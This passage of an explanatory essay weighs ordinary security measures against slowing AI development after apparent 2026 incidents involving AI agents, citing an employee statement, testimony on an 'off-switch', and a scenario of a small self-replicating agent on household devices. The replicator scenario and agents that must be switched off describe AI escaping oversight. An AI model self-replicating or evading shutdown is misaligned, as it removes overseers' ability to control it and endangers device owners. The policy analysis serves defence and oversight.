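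Lists of effects, expiring keys and drills mostly burden the firm that profits from the agent. It makes sense to start with these measures, because identity checks and shutdown powers also affect people who have nothing to do with agents.

### Ordinary security or slower development

Many security practitioners saw the 2026 incidents as failures of ordinary practice. Most of the measures a single firm can take are ones security teams already use, such as short-lived credentials, restricted access and emergency rehearsals.

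Others want development to slow down while people build the rest. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement in August asking the federal government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, told Axios that the industry needs rules that everyone agrees on, enforced "uniformly and fairly". In September, three state lawmakers made a milder request, asking the leading companies to form a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier found that half of US adults think development should pause.

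Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argued for an "off-switch" before Canadian parliamentarians. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, he uses the term to mean the technical, institutional and legal capacity to restrict the development and use of the most powerful AI systems if governments ever decide to. He wants countries to be able to make, verify and enforce agreements on such restrictions, and says the political will to stop doesn't yet exist.

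The two sides disagree mainly about whether defenders will have time to learn from their mistakes. Every developer in the 2026 incidents could still switch off its agents, so each had a chance to repair the faults and try again. Defenders might not get that chance against a small replicator on household devices. Zhou and Freeman thought such a replicator might be possible soon after the end of 2026. Device makers, internet providers and governments control the safeguards that would help most against it, and many of those safeguards exist only as proposals.

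Ordinary security practice is probably enough for an agent that depends on a model served by one provider, as long as someone actually reads the summaries before renewing the keys. It is not enough for an agent with its own copy of an open-weight model, because the firm that follows good practice may have no connection with that agent. Slower development would help with such agents by delaying the release of more capable small models. People would still have the models they had already downloaded, so the benefit depends on whether manufacturers and providers use the extra months to repair devices and agree on who may order a copy removed.
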